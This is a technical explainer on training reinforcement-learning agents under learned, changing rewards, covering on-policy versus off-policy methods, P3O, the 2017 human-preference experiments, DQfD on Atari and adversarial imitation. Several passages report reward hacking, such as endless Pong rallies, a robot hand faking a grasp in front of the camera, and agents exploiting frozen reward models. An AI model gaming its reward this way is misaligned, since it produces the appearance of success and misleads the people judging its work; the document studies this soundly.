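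The factor p(1 − p) shrinks as a policy settles on one action. It is 0.0475 for a policy that chooses L with probability 0.95, and 0.000999, about 48 times smaller, for one that chooses L with probability 0.999. With exact gradients and a learning rate of 1, the first policy needs about 30 updates before it chooses R half the time, and the second needs more than 1,100. The second policy was about 5% better under the old reward.

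TRPO and the Adam optimiser both scale up small gradients, but this solves only part of the problem. When the policy chooses L with probability 0.999, about nine in ten batches of 100 episodes contain no R. Once the critic has learned that L is worth 0, the advantages in such a batch are all zero, so the gradient is zero too and scaling it has no effect. At 0.95, fewer than one batch in a hundred lacks an R.

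An entropy bonus addresses this by adding a reward for keeping the choice of action random. Entropy measures that randomness, and a coefficient α sets how much it counts. With such a bonus, the best policy under the old reward chooses L with probability

$$P(L) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1/\alpha}}$$

An α of 0.34 gives 0.95, and an α of 0.145 gives 0.999. The larger bonus also hurts performance after the change, since the best policy would still dive about 7% of the time. Designers can reduce the bonus towards the end of training if the reward is fixed, but if it may still change, they have to accept occasional dives to keep the policy able to switch.

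TRPO's limit on each update slows the loss of randomness but doesn't prevent it, because many small updates can still bring the policy to 0.999. Christiano and colleagues expected too little exploration under a changing reward, so they adjusted the entropy bonus, the only standard TRPO setting they changed.

The 900 stored R transitions remain available even if the current policy rarely chooses R. After a reward change, an off-policy agent that relabels its buffer can therefore recover faster than an on-policy agent that has stopped exploring, provided the off-policy agent has already tried the better action.

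### Shifts that leave every comparison unchanged

A refit can also shift every score at once, like the extra 0.1 per step on the walker's long walk. Suppose that L and R led to episodes of equal length and such a refit raised both returns by 10. L now returns 10 and R returns 10.9, while the critic's baseline is still around 0. At p = 0.05, again with a learning rate of 1, an episode with L changes θ by −0.5 and an episode with R changes it by about +10.4. The average change is still 0.043, but the noise is far larger than that.

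That noise can do lasting damage. More than a third of batches of 20 episodes contain no R, and a single update on such a batch cuts the probability of R from 5% to about 3%. An upward shift thus tends to reinforce whatever the agent already does most, until the critic adjusts to the new rewards. A downward shift makes everything the agent does look worse than expected, which pushes it to try something else.

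If episodes differ in length, an offset can change which action is best. Adding *c* to the new reward at every step makes L, which lasts one step, return *c* and R return 0.9 + 1.9*c*, so R is better only if *c* is greater than −1. At *c* = −1.5, L returns −1.5 and R returns −1.95, so the agent does better to dive and end the episode. Comparing clips of equal length would not reveal this problem.

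*Rewarding DINO* (2026), on learning robot rewards from images, states the usual rule that multiplying all rewards by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change the best policy. This holds if the agent cannot affect the episode's length. When it can, Blondé and colleagues explain, rewards that are always negative can lead the agent to end the episode as soon as possible, and rewards that are always positive can make merely staying alive good enough.

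Orsini and colleagues measured the effect on tasks where the episode ends if the robot falls or drops an object. A reward that was always positive worked much better than the alternatives, apparently because it favoured long episodes rather than because it improved imitation. The advantage disappeared when they added an absorbing state, in which a finished episode formally continues and still receives rewards. In the small example, one extra step after L that also earns *c* would make L's return 1.9*c*, so R would be ahead by 0.9 whatever the offset.

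Changing the scale of the reward causes different problems. If all scores double, so does the policy gradient, which has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. The entropy bonus then counts for half as much relative to the reward. With α = 0.34, the best policy under the new reward chooses R 93% of the time, and 99.5% of the time if the scores double. The scale can grow without new information. When people always prefer the same clip, the loss falls from 0.37 to 0.05 as the gap between the scores grows from 0.8 to 3, so further training on the same labels keeps widening the gap unless something limits it.

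Normalizing the rewards to a fixed mean and standard deviation, as Christiano and colleagues did, removes an overall shift or stretch. But if the mean and standard deviation come from the agent's recent steps, they change when its behaviour changes. When the agent chooses R in 5% of episodes, a score of 1 for F is rare, and normalization turns it into 4.5. At 95%, the same score becomes 1.0, and the difference between the returns of R and L shrinks from 4.0 to 0.9, even though the reward model hasn't changed. Computing the mean and standard deviation on a fixed set of steps after each refit avoids this.

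### P3O and updates that use only differences

With language models, the offset can differ from prompt to prompt. People compare two responses to the same prompt, so the reward model could add 3 to the reward of every response to one prompt and subtract 2 from the reward of every response to another without changing its predictions of which response people prefer. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by such an offset, and shows that PPO can make different updates under equivalent rewards.

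Suppose two responses to a prompt score 2.0 and 1.2 and the critic's baseline is 1.6. The advantages are +0.4 and −0.4, so PPO makes the first response more probable and the second less. If refitting the reward model adds 3 to both scores, with the baseline still at 1.6, the advantages become +3.4 and +2.6, and PPO raises the probability of both. Subtracting the average over the whole batch doesn't fix this, because scores for other prompts may have shifted by different amounts.

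The proof assumes that the critic starts from the same values under both rewards. A critic that had already learned the extra 3 would give the same advantages as before. The change in reward therefore causes delay and noise in PPO's training but doesn't change the best policy. The critic has to learn the offsets only once if the reward model is fixed, but it may have to relearn them each time the model is refit.

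P3O, the algorithm that Wu and colleagues propose, does without the critic. The ideal baseline for a prompt is the average score of the policy's responses, and the score of a second, independent response is an unbiased estimate of it. Treating both responses the same way gives, on fresh data,

$$\nabla J = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big)\, \nabla \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_1)}{\pi_\theta(y_2)}\Big]$$

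The gap in the example is 0.8 before and after the refit, so the update is the same. P3O is still sensitive to scale, since doubling the scores doubles the gap. When P3O reuses a pair, it multiplies in the importance weights of both responses and clips the result much as PPO does.

Wu and colleagues tested P3O on summarising forum posts and answering questions, with models of up to six billion parameters. In summarisation, P3O reached almost the same top reward as PPO while staying closer to the original model. In question answering, P3O's answers won 57% of comparisons with PPO's, with GPT-4 as the judge. The reward model stayed fixed, so these results support the method in general but don't show how much it helps when the reward changes.

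*Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), which predicts rewards for unfinished coding tasks, proves that subtracting a group's mean score also exactly removes any offset the whole group shares. With two responses, this leaves each with half the difference between their scores, as in P3O. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) instead rewards a response by its estimated win rate against a reference answer. A response identical to the reference always gets 0.5, which keeps the offset constant, and the win rate is always between 0 and 1. But the policy never sees the reference answer, so a critic that sees it has different inputs from the policy, and a critic that doesn't is missing an input to the reward.

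All three methods need several responses to the same prompt. These are easy to collect from a language model and possible to collect in a simulator that can restart from a given state, but a physical robot rarely faces exactly the same situation twice.

### How robust policy gradients are

Christiano and colleagues (2017) gave robustness to changing rewards as a reason for choosing policy gradients. They noted that such methods had already worked under a changing reward in GAIL, but did not test them against an off-policy alternative. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference learning, explains the choice of on-policy algorithms in the same way. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) still uses PPO for all the methods it compares.

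Part of the claim follows from how the algorithms work. Fresh experience has no stale reward labels, and a stale baseline doesn't bias a gradient that uses complete returns. But an algorithm can compute a policy gradient without fresh data or complete returns, as SAC does, and it then lacks these protections. As Blondé and colleagues point out, GAIL originally learned its value estimates from complete returns. A2C bootstraps from the end of each segment, so GAIL's success is weaker evidence about A2C than the 2017 argument implies.

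Which method does better overall depends on how often the reward changes, how much the policy still explores and whether the off-policy method relabels its stored rewards. Kaufmann and colleagues list several later systems in which methods with a Q(s, a) critic also worked with learned rewards.

On-policy and off-policy methods have been compared on a larger scale in imitation learning. Blondé and colleagues report that two off-policy successors of GAIL needed up to a hundred times fewer steps than GAIL. Sen and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor-Critic Stabilization*, also attribute GAIL's heavy use of samples to its on-policy algorithm. Orsini and colleagues tested PPO against SAC, TD3 and a third off-policy method on ten tasks, with many settings for each. PPO needed far more experience than the other three, which performed about equally well.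 On most tasks, keeping everything in the buffer worked best.

So a changing reward doesn't by itself cancel the off-policy advantage in sample efficiency. The comparison is limited, though, because Orsini and colleagues averaged performance over all of training, which favours fast learners. Also, a discriminator constantly gets new training data and can change gradually, whereas a reward model trained on a few hundred preferences may change abruptly after each labelling session.

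In the same study, agents that started with a good policy copied from the demonstrations usually got worse at first, because the critic and the discriminator were still random. A good starting policy thus offers little protection against bad value estimates. Some discriminators worked best with a learning rate 100 to 300 times lower than the agent's. The researchers suspect that the lower rate prevents overfitting, but it also makes the reward change more slowly.

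The theoretical results are also inconclusive. *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) proves that imitation can converge even when the reward is refitted, without importance weights, on data from earlier policies. However, its policy updates use a model of the environment, unlike SAC's. According to *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020), convergence proofs for adversarial methods such as GAIL require small policy updates. Fresh data may therefore matter less than limiting how far the policy moves between versions of the reward.

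To test robustness directly, one could save the sequence of reward models from one run and then train each algorithm twice, once on the whole sequence and once on the final model alone. The difference between the two results would be the performance that the algorithm loses because the reward changes. Orsini and colleagues compared PPO with SAC under a changing reward, which mixes this loss with the difference in sample efficiency that the two algorithms already show when the reward is fixed.

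## Human preferences with A2C and TRPO, 2017

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used policy gradient methods, expecting them to be robust to a changing reward, but did not test them against off-policy methods. They used A2C for Atari games and TRPO for simulated robots. They also adapted the training procedure to the changing reward, partly to guard against problems that on-policy methods still have.

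### Fifteen tasks with a hidden reward

The agents trained on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each task had a handwritten reward or a game score, which the researchers hid from the agents and used to measure their performance. On Atari, they also covered the part of the screen that displays the score.

In most runs, a program also used the hidden reward to answer the comparisons in place of a person, always preferring the clip with the higher reward. These synthetic labels required no human work, so the researchers could repeat runs and vary the number of labels. For the human runs, they mostly hired contractors, who read a one- or two-sentence description and took three to five seconds per comparison.

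The researchers also removed episodes of variable length. If an episode ends whenever the robot falls, the agent can learn something about the task from the ending, even with the reward hidden. They replaced these endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about from the labels. On Atari, they did not tell the agent when it lost a life or a game ended. These changes also help when the reward changes, because a constant added to every score can no longer make it worthwhile to end an episode early or prolong it.

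### Settings for a changing reward

| Setting | Simulated robots | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | TRPO | A2C |
| Entropy bonus | 0.01 (0.001 for the swimmer) | 0.01 |
| Standard deviation of the learned rewards | 1 | 0.05 |
| Labels on clips of an untrained policy | 25% of the total | 500 |
| Reward-model training before the agent starts | none | 200 epochs |
| Labelling rate after T frames, relative to the start | 2 million / (T + 2 million) | 5 million / (T + 5 million) |
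| Labels the reward model trains on | all so far | the latest 3,000 |

Agent training, labelling and reward model training ran as three asynchronous processes. On Atari, the reward model typically processed one label for every ten steps the agent took. A2C collected five steps from each of 16 parallel games, used these 80 steps for one update and then discarded them. The reward model processed only about eight labels in that time, so all the rewards in a batch came from almost the same model.

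By contrast, while an agent filled a replay buffer of a million transitions, the reward model would have processed about 100,000 labels, or 33 passes over its latest 3,000 labels. The researchers' worry about changing rewards was therefore reasonable for an agent that stores its rewards.

A2C relied more heavily on its critic than TRPO did, so an outdated critic was a greater risk for it. A2C used at most five actual rewards before relying on the critic's estimate. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a steady reward of 1, those five rewards contribute 4.9 to a return of 100, and the critic's estimate makes up the rest. TRPO used λ = 0.97, which blends short and long estimates, so a reward 23 steps ahead has about half its influence directly and half through the critic. If the reward model had changed abruptly, A2C's estimates would have been slower than TRPO's to reflect it. Because the changes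 were small and frequent, A2C's critic presumably had time to adjust.

Christiano and colleagues adjusted the entropy bonus only for TRPO and left A2C's at the standard 0.01. The learned rewards varied much less on Atari, so the same coefficient had twenty times as much weight there relative to the reward. They chose the smaller reward scale so that A2C could keep the settings that worked with real game scores.

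The learned reward was the average of three networks, each trained on a different random sample of the labels and normalized separately. Normalization is easy to get wrong without noticing. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Rahtz, 2018) describes a couple of months of failed training caused by faulty normalization of the rewards and of the reward model's input images. The reward model's accuracy looked fine throughout, and Rahtz found the fault only when he examined the predicted rewards.

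In the Atari experiments, the researchers trained the reward model for 200 epochs (passes over its data) before the agent started learning. They wanted to reduce the risk that the agent would "irreversibly" learn a bad policy from an untrained reward model.

The labelling schedule was a compromise between having a good reward model from the start and adapting it as the agent reached new situations. The Atari formula reduces the labelling rate to half its initial value after five million frames and to a tenth after 45 million. Contractors worked at uneven rates, so the runs with human labels followed the schedule only approximately.

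The limit of 3,000 labels gave new comparisons more weight. In a run with 5,500 labels, the reward model eventually stopped training on the oldest 2,500, including all those that compared clips of the untrained policy. A person who preferred one clip early on would probably still prefer it, so these labels did not go out of date as a stored reward can, but they covered behaviour that the agent had mostly stopped showing. If the agent returned to that behaviour, the reward model might no longer score it accurately.

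A2C's learning rate fell steadily and would have reached zero after 80 million steps, but the runs stopped after 50 million, when it was still three eighths of its initial value. The agent could therefore still adapt to late changes in the reward, though this benefit may have been accidental.

### Results on the robots

With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched the average performance of agents trained on the true reward on all eight robot tasks, but training was less stable and the results varied more. The curves for synthetic labels and the true reward average five runs, while each human-label curve shows a single run.

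Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic labels to equally efficient, depending on the task. On Ant, a four-legged robot, human labels did considerably better than synthetic ones, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful. Progress on Hopper, a one-legged robot, was irregular because one contractor departed from the labelling schedule.

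With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, even though the labels contain no information that the true reward lacks. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit to any behaviour that usually came before high reward. One reviewer found this unconvincing and asked for a more rigorous analysis. In the conference version, the researchers add that the scale of the rewards or the entropy bonus might also be responsible.

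If the entropy bonus improved TRPO's performance by itself, it could have hidden some of the damage from the changing reward. Training on the learned reward still nearly matched training on the true reward, which suggests that this damage was small on average. Because the learned reward was both changing and imperfect, the comparison reflects both effects and does not separate them.

### Results on Atari

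The Atari agents had more trouble. The researchers compared runs trained on 5,500 human labels each with runs trained on synthetic labels and with A2C trained on the true score.

| Game | Result compared with training on the true score |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Synthetic labels matched it or came close, even with only 3,300 labels |
| Seaquest | Synthetic labels came close eventually, but more slowly |
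| Qbert | Synthetic labels came close eventually; with human labels the agent never beat the first level |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Synthetic labels never matched it, though the agent improved considerably |
| Enduro | Human labels exceeded it; the game was hard to learn from synthetic labels |

On most games, human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human labels did worse because of mistakes, disagreements between contractors, and bursts of labelling that covered only a narrow part of the game. In Qbert, short clips may have been too confusing to judge.

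*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) lists Breakout with Qbert as a game where the system failed to work at all, but *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* reports a Breakout score of 20, or 50 with enough labels. By that account the system learned something, though it scored well below a system trained on the true score.

In Enduro, a driving game, the player has to overtake other cars, which an agent acting at random rarely manages to do. A2C therefore struggled even with the true score. People tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, which gave the agent something to learn from much earlier. With these human labels, A2C's results were comparable to those of DQN, the off-policy algorithm, which had learned from the game's own score. DQN's performance is compared only here, and the result shows the benefit of a more helpful reward, but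 not whether DQN could have coped with a changing one.

The averages for synthetic labels and for the true score come from three runs per game, and the results for human labels again come from one. Single runs are weak evidence in this field, so the pattern across many tasks is more reliable than the result on any one game. When Rahtz reran a setting that had worked on the very simple task of moving a dot to the centre of a square, it succeeded in only one of three attempts.

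### Backflips and other new behaviours

Using the same settings, the researchers trained the Hopper to do repeated backflips with 900 labels, and a two-legged runner to move forward on one leg with 800. An Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, using about 1,300 labels and four million frames of play, although changes in the background disrupted this behavior. The researchers labeled the data for all three tasks themselves.

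OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that teaching a simulated robot to backflip took less than an hour of a person's time and about 70 hours of simulated experience. Writing a reward function for the backflip by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant flip.

### What 50 million steps cost

An Atari run lasted 50 million steps. A2C made one update every 80 steps, or 625,000 in total, and used each step in only one update. At the games' normal speed of 15 steps per second, a person would need about 39 days of nonstop play to collect the same experience. People compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, so they saw at most 275,000 steps, or about half a percent of the total.

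Christiano and colleagues gave prices of about $25 for a run's computing and $36 for 5,000 labels. A single label therefore cost as much as about 14,000 steps, so they could afford to discard experience after one use.

The same figures give a limit on how much an off-policy agent could have saved. If it had needed a tenth as many steps and computing costs had fallen in proportion, the total for a run would have dropped from $61 to about $38.50. This estimate is probably optimistic, because off-policy methods usually do more computation per step.

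The $61 estimate also excludes failed runs and development. Rahtz spent about $850 on computing over eight months to reproduce parts of the work, and a successful Pong agent took up to ten hours to train. The conference version by Christiano and colleagues omits both the price estimate and the claim that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns. It keeps the more general conclusion that a learned reward model reduces the human feedback needed by roughly three orders of magnitude.

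### Labels only at the start

When the researchers froze the reward by collecting all the labels at the start of training, the agent performed poorly. Those labels covered only the agent's early behavior, and the reward model captured only part of the true reward.

In Pong, the clearest example, agents trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

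For example, suppose a simplified reward model gives −1 for missing the ball and 0 for everything else, because it learned from the early clips that misses are bad but not that winning a point is good. An attacking shot that wins the point 90% of the time and loses it 10% of the time has an expected reward of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 under the true score, but −0.1 under this reward model. A safe rally gets 0, so the agent gets the most reward from this model by never attacking.

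The reward model can also score a rally in Pong too highly. Leike and colleagues explain that when feedback stops early, the agent keeps exploring and the reward model must estimate rewards for situations nobody has judged. If it overestimates the reward for one of these situations, the agent learns to seek it out. In their example, the agent got more reward for hitting the ball back and forth than for winning or losing a point.

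This is reward hacking, and on-policy learning doesn't prevent it. The agent learned from fresh experience scored by the current reward model, but that model was wrong about the behaviour the agent had learned. Relabelling a replay buffer would not have helped, since the same model would have given the same mistaken scores. New labels can correct the mistake if people compare clips of the rallies with clips in which the agent wins a point, and prefer the latter.

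This experiment is the paper's best evidence that a changing reward is worth the added difficulty. The robot results average five runs with 700 synthetic labels, and the Atari results generally average three runs. The Atari agents trained on only early labels had 5,000 labels, compared with 5,500 in the standard setup, but that difference seems too small to explain the endless rallies.

Continued feedback can only correct errors that people can see. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. More comparisons of the same misleading view would have kept rewarding the trick. To fix this, OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

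### The missing off-policy comparison

The researchers tried five other changes, again only to the labels and the reward model. They chose clips at random, used one reward network instead of three, removed part of the protection against overfitting, showed single frames instead of clips on the robot tasks, and fitted the reward model to total scores instead of comparisons. Single frames would have required many more comparisons to get the same results. Comparisons worked much better than scores on the robot tasks, probably because the scale of the true rewards varied so much. On Atari, neither was consistently better.

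In the experiments, choosing pairs of clips at random sometimes worked better than the standard method, which was meant to use labels more efficiently by picking the pairs on which the three reward networks disagreed most.

Christiano and colleagues did not compare policy gradients with DQN or any other off-policy algorithm, and none of the three published reviews of their paper asked for such a comparison. The paper also does not report results without the entropy bonus, so the bonus's contribution is unknown.

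The preference for policy gradients was therefore a design judgement. The experiments show that A2C and TRPO can learn well from a changing reward on many tasks, but not whether an off-policy agent would have done worse, or by how much. *B-Pref* later used PrefPPO, an on-policy baseline that continued the same approach with a newer algorithm. Before that, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) gave a first answer on the off-policy side by training a DQN-based agent on a learned reward in nine Atari games.

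## Two off-policy systems of 2018 that compute rewards when data are drawn

Ibarz and colleagues avoided outdated rewards by not storing rewards in the replay buffer. For each step of an Atari game, their buffer holds the screen image, the joystick move and the next image. The current reward model computes the reward whenever the agent draws that step for training. Also in 2018, Discriminator-Actor-Critic, an imitation-learning system for simulated robots, used the same method with a reward that changed after every episode.

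### A buffer without rewards

The Atari agent used DQfD (deep Q-learning from demonstrations), a version of DQN that begins by imitating recorded games of an expert player. The buffer held the agent's latest million transitions and kept the expert's transitions permanently. As in the original DQN, the agent drew 32 transitions after every four steps, but the reward model computed their rewards before each critic update.

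Each run lasted 50 million steps, divided into 500 iterations of 100,000 steps. The reward model stayed fixed during an iteration and then trained on all the labels collected so far. In the runs with human labels, new labels arrived only about every twelve iterations, but the reward model trained after every iteration, so its scores kept changing even when there were no new labels.

A transition stayed in the buffer for ten iterations, and the agent used it about eight times on average. If the buffer had stored rewards, about 95% of those uses would have come after the reward model had changed. Computing the reward at each draw avoids outdated rewards but takes more computation, with the reward model scoring about 400 million transitions in a full run. Scoring each step once would have required 50 million evaluations, and rescoring the whole buffer after every iteration would have required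 500 million.

The current reward model also scores the expert's transitions. In the earlier example with L and R, an off-policy agent could recover quickly from a changed reward only if it had already tried R. Demonstrations put actions like R in the buffer from the start. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where points are rare and hard to find, the agent made no progress from preferences alone but benefited greatly from demonstrations. Having the demonstrations in the buffer explains only part of this benefit, because DQfD also trains the agent directly to prefer the expert's actions.

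### What can still go out of date

The critic still reflects older rewards for a while. Its targets use a copy of the critic that stays fixed for 8,000 steps at a time, and they cover the next one or three steps. If the critic stored a separate value for each state, each new copy could spread the effect of a changed reward back by at most three steps. That effect would reach back fewer than 40 steps, about two and a half seconds of play, before the reward model changed again. With γ = 0.99, a reward 40 steps ahead still has two thirds of its weight. A neural network doesn't follow this count exactly.

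The priorities for drawing transitions can also go out of date. DQfD draws each transition with a probability proportional to the square root of its error, the gap between the critic's estimate and its target. It computes this error when the transition enters the buffer and again whenever the agent draws it. Retraining the reward model changes the errors throughout the buffer, but each transition's stored priority stays the same until the agent next draws it.

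Suppose a transition enters the buffer with an error one sixteenth of the typical size. Its chance of selection is a quarter of the average, so the agent draws it about once every five iterations. Even if the next reward model scores it very differently, its priority stays the same until it is drawn, and there is about a one in seven chance that it leaves the buffer without a single draw. Outdated priorities therefore delay corrections, but they don't cause the critic to train on wrong rewards.

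Comparisons don't determine the scale of the rewards, so Ibarz and colleagues set it separately. Every 100,000 steps, they rescaled the rewards to zero mean and a standard deviation of 0.05 over all the labelled clips. The set of labelled clips changes more slowly than the agent's recent behaviour, so a new habit has less effect on the scale. They chose 0.05 by experiment and found it important for stable training.

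In DQfD, the scale of the rewards also determines how much the demonstrations influence training. The algorithm trains the critic to value the expert's move at least 1 higher than any other, which is 20 standard deviations of the reward for a single step. If the rewards doubled, the same margin would be only 10 standard deviations.

### DQN and A2C on six games

The full schedule provided 6,800 labels, 500 of them before the main training began. Other runs used a half, a quarter or a sixth as many. Most labels were synthetic, as in the 2017 work. Ibarz and colleagues also trained DQN without demonstrations and compared its scores with those of A2C, the policy-gradient agent used in 2017.

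| Game | DQN, 6,800 labels | DQN, 3,400 labels | A2C, 5,500 labels | A2C, 3,300 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 3,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 1,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Qbert | 5,800 | 7,800 | 13,000 | 5,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 800 |

With the larger numbers of labels, DQN did better in Breakout and Enduro, and A2C did better in the other four games, though only slightly in Pong. The runs with 3,400 and 3,300 labels give a fairer comparison. In those runs, DQN led in three games, A2C led in two, and they tied in Seaquest. But the scores are noisy. In Qbert, DQN scored 2,000 points more with half the labels than with all of them.

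The largest relative gap is in Enduro, where the agent of Christiano and colleagues struggled even with the true score, so a changing reward explains little of it. Neither DQN nor A2C is consistently better on the remaining games.

The two systems differed in more than the learning algorithm. The DQN system had one reward network instead of three, chose clips at random instead of by disagreement between networks, and used all the labels instead of the latest 3,000. Its reward also stayed the same for 100,000 steps at a time, which gave the critic time to adjust.

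Both agents trained for 50 million steps, so the table compares final scores, not sample efficiency. It also omits running time. In the runs with human labels, twelve iterations took about six hours, which implies about ten days for a full run, compared with about a day for Christiano and colleagues. The hardware may have differed, but DQN's reuse of data did not make these runs fast.

The effect of the learned reward is clearer when it is compared with the true score, using the same DQfD agent with demonstrations. The agent scored lower with the learned reward in seven of the nine games. It reached 4,100 instead of 5,170 in Beamrider, 85 instead of 310 in Breakout, and 35,000 instead of 106,000 in Hero. It scored higher in Pong and Private Eye.

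The worst result was in Seaquest, where the agent scored 500 instead of 12,400. It never learned to bring its submarine to the surface for air. Ibarz and colleagues explain that the penalty for running out of air was small, because they had removed the ends of episodes, and that staying down left more time to shoot. The comparisons also didn't show how many more points a player earns by bringing divers to the surface. The agent would have learned the same habit from a fixed reward with the same errors.

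### Training a new agent on the finished reward model

Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from the best run on each game, froze it and trained a new agent from scratch. If changes in the reward had hurt training much, this agent should have done clearly better, because its reward model was fully trained and fixed from the start.

It did not do significantly better in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found ways to collect reward without playing well.

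The reward models' weakness was partly in the timing of their rewards. They generally matched the true score better over 1,000 steps than over 25. Suppose a player earns a point for picking up a key, and the reward model gives 0.5 for reaching towards the key and 0.5 for taking it. Any clip that shows the whole event has the correct total of 1. But an agent that keeps reaching for the key and backing away gets a reward of 0.5 each time without ever scoring a point.

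When the agent and the reward model train together, behaviour that exploits the reward model soon appears in the clips that people label, and new labels can lower its reward. Ibarz and colleagues still saw the game score drop temporarily in joint training while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes. They found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen.

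Freezing the reward model stops the reward from changing, but it also removes the new labels. In the three games with reward hacking, the loss of new labels clearly mattered more. In the other six, the two effects could have cancelled out. The joint training results also came from only three runs per game, so a small benefit from a stable reward could have gone unnoticed. Even so, the results make it unlikely that a changing reward is the main problem. For this agent, which never trained on outdated rewards, errors in the reward model did more harm than changes to it, and the changes corrected those errors. An agent that stored its rewards might have done worse in joint training, but the experiments did not include one.

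New labels also help only when they are correct. In Breakout and Pong, the human annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit after the restart.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied why a new agent can fail on a reward model that worked well for the first agent. They trained SAC and a reward model together on HalfCheetah, then froze the reward model and trained new agents on it. They varied the first agent's total practice from one to eight million steps while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. When the first agent had more practice, it did better, but the new agents did worse.

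McKinney and colleagues suggest that the labels cause these failures. A well-practised agent mostly produces good clips, so the reward model is trained on few examples of how a bad runner becomes a good one. A new agent has to start from that stage, which the original agent has already passed. Ibarz and colleagues had used a single reward network. On a small grid task, averaging five networks prevented these failures, because the average was less likely to give a very high score to an unfamiliar state.

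Frozen rewards sometimes work. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, new policies trained on repaired rewards performed near-optimally in simulations of traffic control, blood-sugar monitoring and a pandemic. In the blood-sugar task, however, performance deteriorated when training lasted much longer than the reward repair had. A reward model can thus be accurate enough for the policies that appeared during its own training and still fail when a policy is trained against it for longer.

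### GAIL and a reward that changes by design

In preference learning, the reward could settle down once the labels covered everything the agent does. In adversarial imitation, it keeps changing for as long as the agent does. GAIL, which Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced, repeats three steps:

1. The current policy produces a fresh batch of experience.
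2. The discriminator takes one training step towards telling this batch from the expert's demonstrations.
3. TRPO updates the policy once, with rewards from the new discriminator.

Let D be the probability, according to the discriminator, that a step came from the expert. GAIL's reward for the step is −log(1 − D). The best possible discriminator compares how common the step is in each source:

$$D = \frac{\text{expert's share}}{\text{expert's share} + \text{agent's share}}$$

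Suppose a certain stride makes up 10% of the expert's steps but only 1% of the agent's. Then D is 0.91 and the reward is 2.40. Once the agent uses the stride as often as the expert does, D falls to 0.5 and the reward to 0.69. If the stride rises to 20% of the agent's steps, the reward drops to 0.41. The demonstrations and people's opinion of the stride stay the same throughout. If the buffer stored the early reward of 2.40, training on it would keep pushing the agent to use the stride more, even after the agent already used it often enough.

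TRPO avoids this problem by discarding each batch. GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance on the harder robot tasks, and it matched the expert on Humanoid. Ho and Ermon used λ = 0.97, as Christiano and colleagues later did with TRPO, so GAIL's results are quite relevant evidence for the 2017 robot experiments.

GAIL also used no entropy bonus on eight of its nine tasks. This is compatible with the concern about exploration under a changing reward, because GAIL's reward itself discourages a policy from settling on one action too early. As the stride example shows, an action earns less when the agent uses it more than the expert does. A reward model trained on preferences has no built-in correction of this kind.

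Ho and Ermon note that GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of experience. On most of the robot tasks, it collected 50,000 steps in each of 500 iterations, or 25 million in total, and on Humanoid it collected 75 million. TRPO had needed a comparable number of steps to train the experts on the true reward, so GAIL's need for so much experience seems to come mainly from on-policy learning rather than the changing reward.

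### Discriminator-Actor-Critic

In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) replaced TRPO with TD3 and added a replay buffer. The agent plays one episode and adds it to the buffer. The discriminator then gets one update per step of the episode, followed by the same number of TD3 updates. The latest discriminator computes each transition's reward when TD3 draws it from the buffer. After a 1,000-step episode, the critic and policy therefore get 1,000 updates before the reward changes again.

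Computing rewards when data are drawn avoids outdated labels, as in the Atari system. But the discriminator also learns from the buffer, where old transitions show what earlier agents did, and it is supposed to compare the expert with the current agent. Ibarz and colleagues did not have this problem because a preference between two old clips is still valid.

Discriminator-Actor-Critic uses the reward log D − log(1 − D). With the best possible discriminator, this is the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's share to the agent's. Suppose the expert and the current agent both use the stride in 10% of their steps, but the stride makes up only 2% of the buffer. The reward should be log 1, or 0. A discriminator trained on the buffer gives log 5, or 1.61, because the buffer reflects how the agent used to behave. Even though the reward is newly computed, the agent is still rewarded for using the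 stride more.

Importance weights would correct the error. In the example, each stride in the buffer would get a weight of five, because strides are five times as common under the current policy as in the buffer. Kostrikov and colleagues write out this correction but don't use it, because the frequencies are hard to estimate and the weights could make the discriminator's updates very noisy. They found that the algorithm worked well without it.

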